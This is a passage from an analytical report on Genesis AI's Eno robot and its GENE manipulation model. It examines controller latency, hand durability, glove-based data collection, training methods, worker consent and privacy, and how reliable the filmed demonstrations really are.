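Genesis AI ran two comparisons between its controller and the supplier's on a pair of purchased arms. It published the results in May, before it had shown Eno.

In one test, an arm traced a circle 15 cm in diameter in 4 seconds. The average error was about 20 mm with the supplier's controller and about 2 mm with Genesis AI's. In another, a single joint swung smoothly back and forth. The delay was about 80 ms with the supplier's controller and 9 ms with Genesis AI's, or about 3 ms with specially tuned settings.

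Delay could explain about half of the error in the circle test. The circle is about 47 cm around (15 × π), so the hand moves at about 12 cm per second. If the arm had the same 80 ms delay as the single joint, the hand would trail its target by about 9 mm, nearly half of the 20 mm error. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as a soft controller, friction or looseness in the gears. With a 9 ms delay, the hand would trail by about 1 mm, roughly half of the 2 mm error.

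This is only an illustration, because the delay figure comes from a different movement of a single joint, and the arm has several. It also assumes that the company measured the distance to where the hand should have been at each moment. If it measured the distance to the nearest point on the circle, a hand that was late but still on the circle would have had no error.

Delay matters more in fast movements. The table multiplies each delay by three hand speeds to show how far behind the hand would be.

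| Hand speed | 80 ms delay | 9 ms delay | 3 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm per second (the circle test) | 9 mm | 1 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 50 cm per second | 40 mm | 4.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| 1 metre per second | 80 mm | 9 mm | 3 mm |

A robot copying a quick human reach would lag several centimetres behind with the supplier's controller, but the new controller makes the gap small enough that GENE can plausibly correct it from camera images. The measurements therefore support the company's argument that better control makes human recordings more useful.

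These measurements do not show that the arm can insert a plug. An average error of 2 mm is too large for many connectors, so the robot would still have to correct itself by sight and touch. The 9 ms delay also excludes the time GENE needs to process an image and choose a movement, which could be much longer.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the new controller's advantage. Genesis AI compared its software with the supplier's default settings, which an expert could perhaps have improved. It gave one average for each controller, without the number of runs, the spread of the results or the load on the arm. The 3 ms figure may also require a stiffer arm than delicate work allows. Even so, a tenfold reduction in error on the same arms is too large to attribute to settings alone.

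Eno could perform better or worse than the bought-in arms, because the company now designs its own motors and gearboxes. Performance could improve because one team can fit the hardware and software to each other, or decline because the design is new.

### Grip, wear and repair

A controller test lasts seconds, so it can't show whether a robot will hold up for the months of work a factory requires. Pei considers durability the first obstacle to putting robot hands to work. Companies that install robots say some widely used hands break down after lifting 5 kg only about 50 times. Forbes gave 5 kg as the top of Eno's payload range.

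Genesis AI has given no grip strength or working life for its hand. Pei collected such figures for several competitors' hands, but they come from the makers themselves.

| Hand | Drive | Active degrees of freedom | Stated force | Stated life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Hand 1.0 | Direct | 20 | None | None |
| Wuji Hand | Direct | 20 | About 15 newtons per fingertip | Over 300,000 cycles |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | Direct | 21 | 70 newtons of grip | None |
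| DexHand021 Pro | Tendon | 22 | 50 newtons | Over 300,000 cycles |

Fingertip force limits how much weight a hand can hold between its fingertips. Suppose a thumb and an opposing finger each press with 15 newtons, and the soft skin has a friction coefficient of 0.8. Friction on the two sides can then support 2 × 0.8 × 15 = 24 newtons, or about 2.4 kg. To lift 5 kg, the hand would have to wrap around the object or support it from below, which is not always possible with a smooth box.

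A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, according to Pei, and the leading hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. If one hand made all the grasps, it would reach its rated life in 30 to 63 days. Pei warns against reading this as a replacement schedule, because makers test with different loads and define failure differently. A human-sized hand from the Chinese company Unitree sells for about $6,500. If a robot did need a new hand at that price every two months, the replacements would cost $39,000 a year, compared with the unverified $90,000 price for a whole Eno.

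Other parts can break too. In Figure's trial at a BMW factory, the forearm failed most often. Eno's two hands contain 40 powered joints, and the soft skin that helps them grip will probably wear down with use. Forbes noted that Eno's shell hides its motors and cables and has no visible screw holes, which looks neat but could slow repairs by making broken parts harder to reach. Some competing hands let a technician replace a sensor without taking the finger apart.

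eWeek's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs* lists payload and safety validation among the things the company still has to prove, along with the ability to work a full shift. Zhou has said that the first deployments are partly meant to improve reliability, and in June expected about a year and a half of development before serious large-scale deployment. The first production batch was only about ten robots, so faults that appear once in several thousand hours of work could take months to find.

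## How Eno's AI model is trained and whether more data helps

People wearing sensor gloves and head cameras record themselves at work. Genesis AI combines these recordings with video from people who wear only a camera and with ordinary internet video, and pre-trains GENE on the mixture. It then aligns the model with a small amount of data from real robots and fine-tunes it for particular tasks.

### What each kind of recording captures

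| Recording | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Glove plus head camera | Finger movements, touch and the worker's view | The robot's own motor commands and delays |
| First-person video alone | Natural work in many different places | Touch, force and any finger hidden behind an object |
| Internet video | A huge variety of objects and actions | Touch and exact hand positions |
| Robot steered by a person | Commands and joint positions that fit the robot | The speed and variety of ordinary work |

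A head camera can film a hand tightening the lid of a jar, but it doesn't record how hard the fingers squeeze, and the lid hides some of the fingertips. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) quotes an Nvidia product director as saying that recognising an activity is different from understanding "exactly how a hand grips a tool". Developers have started asking for wrist cameras as well, because a head camera can miss the moment when the hand touches the object.

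Large older video collections such as Ego4D don't include hand positions recorded during filming. Software can estimate finger positions from video, but the estimates are noisy. *EgoDex* therefore used Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks each finger with several cameras, to record 829 hours of people handling objects.

Genesis AI's glove tracks the fingers with an electromagnetic field, so it doesn't need a camera view of them. The company has not described the layout. In a typical glove of this kind, a small transmitter on the back of the hand produces a weak magnetic field, and sensors on the fingers measure its strength and direction. The strength falls with the cube of the distance, so a fingertip that moves from 10 cm to 11 cm away receives a signal about 25% weaker. Software combines these readings with the lengths of the finger bones to calculate the angle of each joint.

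This works when the hand is inside a box or behind a bundle of cables. Commercial electromagnetic gloves track 25 joints 120 times a second, according to Pei, but nearby metal and motors interfere with them. That could be a problem for Genesis AI, whose first market is factories. The company has given no accuracy figures for its glove.

The glove also has an electronic skin with a dense array of touch sensors. Many such skins use a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, though the company has not said which type it chose. The company says people and robots can use the same interface. If so, a firm pinch should produce similar readings on both, and GENE would not have to learn how a person's touch signals correspond to a robot's.

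### The glove's cost and speed

Genesis AI says that the glove's hardware costs 100 times less than "typical options" and that it collects data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation. Popa says the glove costs $300, so a typical option would have to cost $30,000.

Well-known motion-capture gloves sell for roughly $2,000 to $5,000, or 7 to 17 times as much as the company's glove. Pei prices a low-cost teleoperated research robot with two arms at about $28,000: $5,000 for the hands, $7,000 for the teleoperation equipment and $16,000 for the arms. That is 93 times the price of one glove, or 47 times the price of a pair. The company's claim is therefore roughly right if it is comparing a glove with a whole robot, but greatly exaggerated if it is comparing gloves.

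Hardware is also a small part of the cost. A person who earns $20 an hour and records for 2,000 hours a year is paid $40,000, whether the glove costs $300 or $3,000. Recording people while they do their normal jobs saves more than buying cheaper gloves, because someone is already paying for their time.

The "five times" figure comes from internal testing, and the company did not name the tasks or the teleoperation equipment. "Up to" presumably means the best case. The choice of equipment can greatly change such a ratio. In one user study that Pei describes, a new teleoperation system collected 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations as one older system and 17.2 times as many as another, so the two older systems differed by a factor of more than five.

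In *SEED-UMI*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an exoskeleton, a frame with a sensor at each of 20 joints, that fits both a person's hand and a robot's. People who wore it and did the tasks themselves collected data 3.0 times as fast as people who used it to steer the robot. Genesis AI's figure is higher than this independent result, but plausible for a favourable task.

The company also says the glove data is better quality. Yu and colleagues tested the same claim for their own device by training robots on each kind of recording, with 100 demonstrations per task. They used five tasks and three learning methods and gave each combination 20 attempts, so each average below is based on 300 attempts.

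| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 71.7% |
| Human recordings, basic conversion | 57.3% |
| Human recordings, conversion corrected for contact | 70.0% |

Human recordings were about as good as teleoperation overall. They were better for putting an earbud in its case and throwing a ball into a basket, and worse for driving screws and wiping a table. At equal quality, human recordings have a large advantage because they can be collected three times as fast.

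The middle row is less encouraging for Genesis AI, which says its human-like hand effectively removes the need for complex conversion. The exoskeleton had the same joints and segment lengths on the person and the robot, yet success was almost 13 points lower until the researchers corrected for friction and load by recording 250 human grasps and having the robot replay each one. Genesis AI will probably need a similar correction, at least for forceful work. A soft glove can also slide over the skin, which adds an error that a rigid frame mostly avoids.

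### How GENE learns to produce movement

The simplest way to train a robot model is to have it predict a movement and penalise the squared distance from the movement a person made. This fails when people do the same job in different ways. Suppose workers have to reach past a mug to get to a plug, and half reach 8 cm to the right of the mug while half reach 8 cm to the left. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint, where the mug is, so the robot knocks it over.

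GENE uses flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn random noise into a realistic movement in small steps. Each training example starts with a real movement, x₁, and a random number, x₀. The software also picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real movement. The network receives x_t and t, along with the camera images and the instruction, and has to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. The training error is

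(network's prediction − (x₁ − x₀))²

averaged over many examples.

For example, if a worker reached 8 cm to the right (x₁ = 8) and the random number is −2 (x₀ = −2), the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 8 = 0.5. It is 3 at t = 0.5 and 5.5 at t = 0.75. The correct answer is 10 in all three cases, because a point that starts at −2 and moves at a speed of 10 reaches 8 at t = 1.

On the robot, the software starts from fresh noise, without a recorded answer. Suppose the noise is 1 and every worker in the training data moved right. A well-trained network predicts a speed of 7. The software moves the point a quarter of the way, to 2.75, and runs the network again. The next three steps take the point to 4.5, 6.25 and then 8, which becomes the robot's movement.

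With the left-handed route back in, a point at 3 when t = 0.5 could have come from noise of −2 and a reach to the right, or from noise of 14 and a reach to the left (0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × (−8) = 3). If the noise follows a standard bell curve, nearly all values lie between −3 and 3, and 14 practically never occurs. The network therefore predicts a speed very close to 10 and sends the point to the right. In this example, starting noise above zero ends up on the right of the mug, noise below zero ends up on the left, and almost nothing ends up in the middle.

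One second of real movement for two 20-joint hands, recorded at 50 moments, consists of 2,000 numbers, not counting the arms. The formula is the same for each number, but the network predicts them all together, so the fingers can stay coordinated. Each step adds time because the network has to run again. Four steps of 20 milliseconds would take 80 milliseconds, about the delay that Genesis AI removed from its purchased arms by rewriting their control software. The company has not said how many steps GENE takes.

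### Training on recordings with missing parts

Only some of the training data includes touch, and only the robot data includes motor commands. Internet video has neither. GENE has to learn from incomplete recordings to make use of most of the company's data.

Genesis AI therefore trains GENE on what it calls a joint distribution over vision, language, hand positions, touch and action. The model learns which combinations of these occur together, without needing all of them in every recording. The company does not explain how it handles missing signals, but a common approach is to put a placeholder where a signal is missing and leave that signal out of the training error. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned placeholder in a similar flow-matching model at Nvidia, because human videos contain no readings from a robot's joints.

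Suppose the data includes three clips of someone squeezing a sponge. An internet clip shows how the sponge changes shape, a head-camera clip adds the approximate position of the fingers, and a glove clip adds the pressure. Because the sponge looks similar in all three, the model can connect what it learned from each.

Once trained, such a model can answer different questions, depending on which signals it receives and which it has to fill in from noise:

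| Given | Filled in | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Images and an instruction | Movement | Controlling the robot |
| Images and a movement | The images that follow | Predicting the result of an action |
| Images before and after | The movement in between | Adding movements to ordinary video |
| Images and hand positions | Touch | Estimating contact where no sensor recorded it |

The approach in the third row could turn internet video, which has no recorded hand movements, into something closer to a demonstration. But a filled-in signal is a guess based on other recordings. If most of the glove data came from handling cables and boxes, the model's estimate of the pressure needed to hold an egg could be badly wrong.

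Genesis AI says GENE can also build on two kinds of networks that others have already trained: vision-language models, which connect pictures with words, and world models, which predict how a video will continue after an action. The company does not name the networks behind GENE-26.5.

### How much robot data a new task needs

GENE learns what a task looks like from human recordings, but it still has to learn how the robot's cameras and joints behave. Genesis AI uses "a small amount of robot data" for this and doesn't say how much. Zheng and colleagues used 4 hours of robot data, together with 50 hours of people doing similar tasks, filmed with the same camera arrangement. The recordings covered 344 tabletop tasks.

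Genesis AI then fine-tunes GENE on robot data specific to each task. The company says most of the difficult skills in its demonstration films needed less than one hour of this data, or fewer than 200 episodes for skills that last under 20 seconds. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 200 episodes of 20 seconds come to about 67 minutes.

That hour includes only recording time. If an operator needs another 40 seconds after each attempt to put everything back, 200 episodes take more than three hours. It is also unclear whether a "skill" is a whole demonstration or one step of it. The company's four-minute cooking task has more than 20 steps, which average about 12 seconds each. If every step counted as a skill and needed nearly an hour of data, the whole meal would have required up to 20 hours of data.

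Even 20 hours would be modest for such a complex task. But a plant with 50 kinds of connector would need more than 160 hours of an operator's time if each kind required its own 200 episodes. It would need very little if GENE could apply what it learned from the first few kinds to the rest.

### What Genesis AI found when it added data

By May 2026, Genesis AI and its partners had collected more than 200,000 hours of data. The company did not say how much came from gloves, but it was still arranging to put them into workplaces at the time, so video probably made up most of the total.

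Genesis AI reports three results. They all point the same way, but they measure different things.

- **Prediction error:** Larger models and more computing power reduced the validation loss, which is the error on recordings kept out of training. This is an open-loop measure.
- **Zero-shot performance:** Models with more pre-training data did better in simulation. Each point on the company's graph covers 200 test set-ups and over 150 hours of robot time. The whole graph would have taken 2,700 hours with real robots, so it can have at most 18 points.
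- **Fine-tuning:** On real robots, models with more pre-training data learned new tasks faster, needed less data and ended up performing better. The company excluded these tasks from pre-training and collected about 20 to 30 minutes of data for most of them.

The third result is the most relevant to customers because it comes from unfamiliar tasks on real hardware. The company also describes it in the least detail, without giving a success rate or the number of attempts.

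The other two have similar gaps. The text omits the sizes of the models, the amount of computing power, the loss values and the hours of data behind each point. It also omits absolute success rates for the simulated tests and any score for a competitor's model on the same tasks. "Stronger zero-shot generalization" could describe an improvement from 5% to 10% or one from 45% to 90%, and only the second would interest a factory operator.

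The loss values would be hard to interpret even if they were public. In the mug example, pure noise contains no information about whether the worker went left or right, so even a perfect network's best prediction from it is always off by 8, a squared error of 64. A falling loss therefore shows that a model is improving, but not how close it is to doing the job.

### What other studies found

*EgoScale* is the closest published quantitative test of the same idea. Zheng and colleagues pre-trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, with finger positions estimated by software. They then fine-tuned each model on a small number of robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested it on a robot with 22-joint hands. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe.

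Validation loss fell almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each doubling of the data reduced the loss by about the same amount. The robot's average completion score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, was 0.30 with 1,000 hours and rose with every larger dataset.

With a logarithmic relation, progress is predictable, but each equal improvement takes more data than the last. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours takes 19,000 extra hours, while repeating that improvement would take another 380,000, for a total of 400,000. Genesis AI's 200,000 hours are ten times the largest dataset in the study, and a trend based on five data points may not continue that far.

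These results make Genesis AI's own findings more believable, though they are not entirely neutral evidence, since Nvidia later invested in the company. They also raise doubt about whether the glove is needed, because the improvement came almost entirely from video. Human recordings can evidently also help robots without human-like hands, since pre-training on them raised the success rate of a robot with three-fingered hands by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks tested.

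The best evidence for gloves comes from Liber-0, the robot model whose developers also found that a more human-like wrist and camera position helped. According to Pei, they reported that 10,000 hours of glove data were more useful than 2 million hours of web video when the later training was identical. In that test, an hour of glove data was at least as useful as 200 hours of web video. But *EgoScale* used first-person video with estimated finger positions, which is much better than ordinary web video, so gloves probably have a smaller advantage over that data.

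More human data does not always help. Pei also describes DexWild, a 2025 study in which five parts human data to one part robot data gave worse results than two to one. Zheng and colleagues used far more human data than that, but trained on most of it first and added the robot data afterwards. Genesis AI follows the same order, which may avoid the problem.

Together, the studies make it likely that more data will improve GENE, but they give much less support for using total hours to measure progress. If the Liber-0 result holds for GENE, 10,000 more hours of glove data could improve Eno more than a million more hours of internet data.

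### How Generalist AI and Sunday collect data

Generalist AI and Sunday, which is building a household robot called Memo, also record people instead of relying on teleoperation. The companies differ mainly in whether the person or the robot has to adapt. Sunday's glove is shaped like its robot's hand, so people have to work within that hand's limits. Generalist AI also uses wearable devices to record people, and the robots it has shown mostly use two-jawed grippers.

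NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes young men at Objectways, an Indian data company, using handheld robot-like claws to screw lids on and off bottles about 100 times. The workers adapt to the gripper, so their movements fit it from the start, and the gripper can be simple and sturdy. But nobody could assemble a wire harness at normal speed while holding the claws, so the recording has to be done separately from normal work.

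Genesis AI lets workers use all five fingers and their usual tools, but it then has to build a much more complex robot hand. Its approach will be worthwhile only if customers need work that simpler hands can't do.

| Company | What people wear | Reported amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis AI | Five-fingered glove and head camera | Over 200,000 hours, including video |
| Generalist AI | Wearable recording devices | 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours |
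| Sunday | Glove shaped like the robot's hand | About 10 million episodes from homes |

Pei took the last two amounts from press and industry reports. Sunday's episodes would total about 56,000 hours if they average 20 seconds, or about 167,000 hours if they average a minute. Genesis AI is therefore not obviously ahead in quantity, and it is behind Generalist AI if wearable recordings are more useful than video.

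Plain first-person video is becoming easy to buy. Shao reports that Memories.ai, a start-up with $16 million in funding, says its paid contributors recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing. The company wants 10 million hours by March 2027. Figure pays people to film everyday tasks, and Physical Intelligence has tested mixing human video with teleoperation. This weakens the argument Genesis AI's investors made in 2025 that a company with its own data pipeline has a lasting advantage. Recordings of touch and exact finger movement are still scarce, so competitors would find the glove data hardest to replace.

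### Pay, consent and privacy

More than 100 workers around the world wear Genesis AI's gloves and headset cameras, according to a TechCrunch report that Dina cites. If 100 people each recorded for 2,000 hours in a year, they would produce 200,000 hours, as much as the company's whole collection in May.

Genesis AI does not say in its announcements what these workers earn for the recordings, whether they can refuse, or who can see the footage. The company says people wear the gloves "while working as usual" at its partners' facilities. Their employers are therefore part of the arrangement, and employees may find it hard to refuse a manager's request.

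Reports from other companies show what can go wrong. NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India for $90 a month. Her employer had told her to wear a camera three times, and she learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots. Some workers in India sign up for such recordings and are paid by the hour, but many others apparently get no explanation. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the industry is also recruiting large numbers of people in China to collect robot data.

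The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*, first published by openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 workers at two garment factories in Delhi's industrial belt. For two weeks they had to wear head cameras from the start-up Egolab.AI, and they received a carton of mango drink as compensation. The start-up's sales material promised that participation was voluntary and that the company muted voices, but workers who opened the cameras found their conversations on the memory cards. Egolab.AI also offered factory owners reports on how long employees were idle and when they gathered to talk.

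Genesis AI's equipment could create the same risks, though none of this is evidence about the company's conduct. A head camera films colleagues and passers-by who never agreed to take part, as well as any documents or screens in view. The glove records in detail how fast and steadily a person works, and an employer could use that record to judge staff unless the contract forbids it.

How workers are treated can also affect the quality of the data. In the Delhi factories, workers complained of headaches and heat, and some repeatedly took the cameras off and put them back on to make the footage useless. A manager said nobody wore one for a full eight-hour shift. Genesis AI needs recordings of people working naturally for long periods, and workers who resent the equipment are unlikely to provide them.

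## What the filmed demonstrations show

On 6 May 2026, Genesis AI released videos of robotic hands cooking, doing laboratory work, bundling cables and playing the piano. The videos are the most direct public evidence of what GENE can do with real objects. In its press release, the company called these demonstrations "the most complex tasks ever performed by robots" and said the robot worked with human-level control and accuracy.

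### What the robot did

Cooking is the longest demonstration, at four minutes and more than 20 steps. The robot cracks an egg with one hand, so some fingers have to hold the shell while others pull it open. It turns a tomato with one hand and slices it with the other. It also uses a towel, a salt mill, a whisk, a spatula and a frying pan. To move the diced tomato, it braces the knife against the cutting board while changing the knife's angle. Gervet called cooking his favourite demonstration because it involves so many difficult tasks in a row, according to a TechCrunch report that AIChief reposted.

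In the laboratory video, the robot pushes a pipette into a disposable tip, moves liquid from a beaker to a tube and ejects the tip. It then screws on a cap 1 cm wide, nudges a small button to open a centrifuge and puts the tube inside. Genesis AI says the work needs millimetre precision, but it gives no measurements of how much liquid reached the tube, which a laboratory would want to know first.

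Of the demonstrations, wire harnessing is the closest to the factory work the company wants to sell. Both hands gather loose cables, hang them on stands and wrap them in tape. In another video, the robot makes a smoothie from solid, soft and liquid ingredients. In a follow-up, it handles a straw in a thin, translucent wrapper and flips the straw around within one hand. In the grasping video, one hand picks up four objects in one trip, using a different grip for each, and drops each into its own bin. A two-jawed gripper would normally need four trips.

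In the Rubik's Cube demonstration, a separate solving program chose the moves, the company's software translated them into instructions in words, and GENE made each turn with two hands. This division of labour is sensible because ordinary software can solve the puzzle easily, while turning one face and holding the rest still is hard for a robot. But the press release lists "high-speed reasoning" among the skills on display, and the solver did that reasoning. Genesis AI believes this is the first general-purpose two-armed robot to solve a cube. The main earlier milestone was OpenAI's one-handed system in 2019.

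Genesis AI used a separate model, not GENE-26.5, to play the piano. It trained that model in simulation with human demonstrations as a guide, using reinforcement learning, in which software tries many movements and learns from how they are scored. According to its technical post, the company did this to test the speed and accuracy of the control software, "and for fun". The press release nevertheless lists the piano among GENE-26.5's achievements.

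### What "autonomous" and "1x speed" mean

Genesis AI labels every video "Autonomous 1x speed", meaning that nobody steered the robot during the recording. The tasks were not new to GENE, because the company had fine-tuned it on robot recordings of them. The cooking task took several hundred recordings, according to Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control*. The same network, with the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training), performed every task except the piano. That is more impressive than using a separate network for each task, because training a network to handle cables can easily make it worse at handling eggs.

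"1x speed" means that the company did not speed up the footage. Genesis AI said the robot works at 60 to 70% of normal human speed, so a person would need about 2.4 to 2.8 minutes for the four-minute cooking task. Its fingers move faster on the piano, at around 130 keystrokes a minute, according to Notebookcheck. That is modest for what the company calls an "ultra-fast" performance, since a pianist who plays four notes to a beat at 120 beats a minute makes 480 keystrokes a minute.

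### Whose hands are in the videos

The robot in the May videos was not Eno. Stuff described the hands as "an isolated contraption" with no mobile body, and the arms came from an outside supplier. The origin of the hands is less clear, because some observers identified them as another manufacturer's product and the company's own statements are inconsistent.

In the press release, Genesis AI presented a "proprietary" robotic hand as part of the system behind GENE-26.5. Gervet told Fox News that "our robotic hands" can make a full omelette. Vivian Sun, a vice president at the company, told TechRadar that the hands "are made proprietary to Genesis AI". Most readers would conclude that the company had designed the hands in the demonstrations.

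Judging by the technical post, however, the robot probably cooked with a hand other than Genesis Hand 1.0. The post describes the hardware that GENE-26.5 was using as "already highly dexterous" but with room to get closer to the human hand, and it calls Genesis Hand 1.0 "the next step". The company had evidently built its own hand by then, because the post includes separate footage of it moving and beside a human hand.

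The post does not name that hand's maker, and the published specifications fit more than one hand. Notebookcheck describes a hand with 20 degrees of freedom and 20 built-in motors, which matches both Genesis Hand 1.0 and the commercially available Wuji Hand from Pei's survey. Sun's wording could also describe a hand that a supplier makes exclusively for Genesis AI. The filmed hands were probably bought or made to order, and the press statements probably failed to distinguish them clearly from Genesis Hand 1.0.

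This matters little for GENE and may even count in its favour, since the model worked with a hand that its developers considered imperfect. It matters more for Eno, because the videos can't show that Genesis Hand 1.0 is strong or precise enough for these tasks, or that Eno's folding tower keeps still while the hands work.

In a talk given the day after Eno's unveiling in June and posted on Dailymotion, a Genesis AI speaker used the May footage to show what GENE could do. The speaker then described Eno's shape and where it is meant to work, but did not mention any task it had completed. More footage has appeared since, including a video in Colinmaire's November article on the funding round. Footage of Eno at work would answer the question about its hardware, but it would not show how often the robot succeeds.

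### How often the robot succeeds

A genuine, uncut video proves that the system can do the task at least once. This is useful evidence, because a hand too weak to crack an egg, or a model that can't coordinate two arms, will never produce a successful take. But the video doesn't show how reliable the robot is, since one that succeeds once in 20 attempts can produce the same video as one that succeeds every time.

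Genesis AI told Business Insider that many individual steps work 90 to 95% of the time, Notebookcheck reports. The hardest steps, such as cracking an egg with one hand and moving sliced tomato with a knife, work 50 to 60% of the time. The company has not told the press how many attempts these rates are based on.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the whole meal. Suppose it has 20 steps, of which two are hard and the other 18 succeed 95% of the time. At the upper figure for the hard steps, the probability of getting through without an error is

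0.95¹⁸ × 0.6² ≈ 14%

At the lower success rates (90% for each of the 18 easier steps and 50% for each of the two hard ones), the robot would complete all 20 steps about 4% of the time. Even if the 18 easier steps never failed, the two hard ones, at 50% to 60% each, would limit its overall success rate to between 25% and 36%.

Like the earlier cable example, this estimate assumes that the steps are independent and that the robot gets one try at each. If it could repeat any failed step once, the range would rise from 4–14% to about 47–67%. The robot could retry after some mistakes, such as a missed grasp, but after dropping an egg it would need another one.

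A film crew can record an impressive video even when the robot usually fails. At a 14% success rate, the crew would need seven attempts on average to record one clean run, or 28 minutes of robot time plus cleanup. At 4%, it would need about 27 attempts, or less than two hours of robot time. Nobody outside Genesis AI knows how many takes the company made.

Factory work needs much higher success rates. At 99% per step, a robot completes a 20-step job about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 99.9%, it completes the job 98% of the time. On a line that repeats the job 500 times a day, that improvement reduces failures from about 90 a day to 10.

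High rates are also slow to prove. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is good for 30 attempts or more.

| Attempts, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
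|---|---|
| 1 | 95% (exact formula) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One success is therefore consistent with almost any success rate. The first row even overstates what a promotional video shows, because the formula assumes that the testers would also have reported a failure, which isn't true of a company that chooses its best take.

Genesis AI could produce better evidence quite easily. In the June talk, its speaker described the normal way to test a robot model, in which the robot tries the same task about 200 times over a full day while someone resets the scene. A factory manager would learn more from the number of failures in 200 attempts at wire harnessing than from any of the videos.

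### Robot studies that count their attempts

Other developers do publish such counts. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the ACE-CaP team had an AI coding agent write a control program for each of eight tasks, including handing a shoe from one arm to the other. The agent could revise a program after watching it fail, but people could reset the scene at most ten times per task. The team then froze each program and ran it 30 times with no human or coding agent involved. The robot succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%. Allowing for chance, its true success rate on these tasks was probably between 88% and 95%.

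One task was plugging in a charger, the kind of job Voss used to illustrate why manipulation is hard. The team tested several ways of helping the agent write the program and ran 30 trials of each resulting program.

| Help available to the coding agent | Successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 18 |
| Written advice and videos of human hands, on request | 22 |
| Written advice and demonstrations on the robot, all at the start | 16 |
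| Written advice and demonstrations on the robot, on request | 26 |
| The same, plus a simulator whenever the agent wanted one | 30 |
| Demonstrations first, then practice only in a simulator | 0 |

In the published counts, the gap between 0 and 30 is too large to be luck, but the gap between 22 and 26 could easily be luck, especially as the team developed only one program under each condition. Even the perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%, which would be too high for most production lines.

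The 92% is not a benchmark for GENE because the *ACE-CaP-0* tasks are shorter, averaging about one to two and a quarter minutes, and each has its own program, whereas GENE uses one network for nearly everything. The useful comparison is in the reporting, since readers can find out how often the charger program failed but not how often GENE drops a cable.

Success rates also depend on how trials are counted. In *ACE-Ego-0* (2026), a human judge marked a trial as successful only if the robot finished the whole sequence without help. For packing shoes, both shoes had to be in the box with the lid closed. In *MoCaP* (2026), an operator stopped the mobile robot if it was about to collide with something and counted the trial as a failure. Genesis AI has not said whether steps that needed a second try count as successes in its 90 to 95% figure.

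Some researchers also test competing methods on the same task. The *MoCaP* robot picked up a box in 16 of 20 trials and a can that started out of its view in 8 of 10. CaP-X, an earlier system, got far enough to attempt a grasp in only 2 of its 20 box trials. It reached 8 of 20 when the researchers gave it better collision avoidance, which means much of its trouble had been with driving rather than grasping. A wheeled robot like Eno could have the same problem, which videos of fixed arms would not show.

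*ACE* (2026) compares its system with π0.5, a robot foundation model from Physical Intelligence. The ACE system assembled a valid formula from loose pieces in 14 of 20 trials, while π0.5 completed none. The ACE researchers chose the task and how to train π0.5, so the comparison doesn't show that π0.5 is a poor model. ACE's own results are more informative. It located the right target every time but finished only 70% of the formulas, so its failures came from carrying out the movements.

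None of these comparisons included GENE, and in each case the developers of the winning method ran the test. Public contests are more independent. *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) reported that two robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds, but that picking up beans with tweezers and opening a jar proved much harder. These results support Genesis AI's view that manipulation is harder than moving around, and suggest that GENE's skills, if reliable, would have been well ahead of much of the field.

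Among Genesis AI's direct competitors, Generalist AI has made the strongest claims about reliability. In April it announced that its GEN-1 model "crosses into production-level success rates", according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Elite Robots (2026), which worked with Generalist AI on the project, says the system stacked blocks more than 1,800 times and folded more than 200 boxes without human intervention. If all those attempts succeeded, the failure rate is probably below 0.17% for the blocks and 1.5% for the boxes. These are also company figures, and folding a box is easier than cooking a meal. But they give customers an indication of how often the system fails, which Genesis AI's videos do not provide.

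### Is this "human-level" manipulation?

Genesis AI describes GENE-26.5 more cautiously in its technical post than in its press release. In the press release, the company calls the model the first robotic brain to provide "human-level physical manipulation capabilities", and Zhou says robots can now do what only human hands could, "reliably, at scale". In the technical post, one heading refers to "near-human level", and the conclusion describes the model as "an early but important step". The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026) presented "human-level" as the company's claim.

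The strongest praise came from the company's investors. Eric Schmidt called its work a "paradigm shift", and Vinod Khosla called the model "groundbreaking". Journalists with no stake in the company were also impressed, based on how the movements looked in the videos. Notebookcheck ranked the videos among the most impressive examples of fine motor control in robotics so far, and TechRadar's reporter remarked on how much the hands moved like human ones.

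No public evidence suggests that the scenes were faked, though Notebookcheck reports that some Reddit viewers doubted they were real. Genesis told a reporter that its robot fails with about half the eggs, which a company faking its results would be unlikely to admit. Pei's survey gives a better reason for doubt, since completing a task is not enough to show that a robot is ready for deployment. Pei also notes that if the number of trials isn't reported, readers can't work it out from a headline score.

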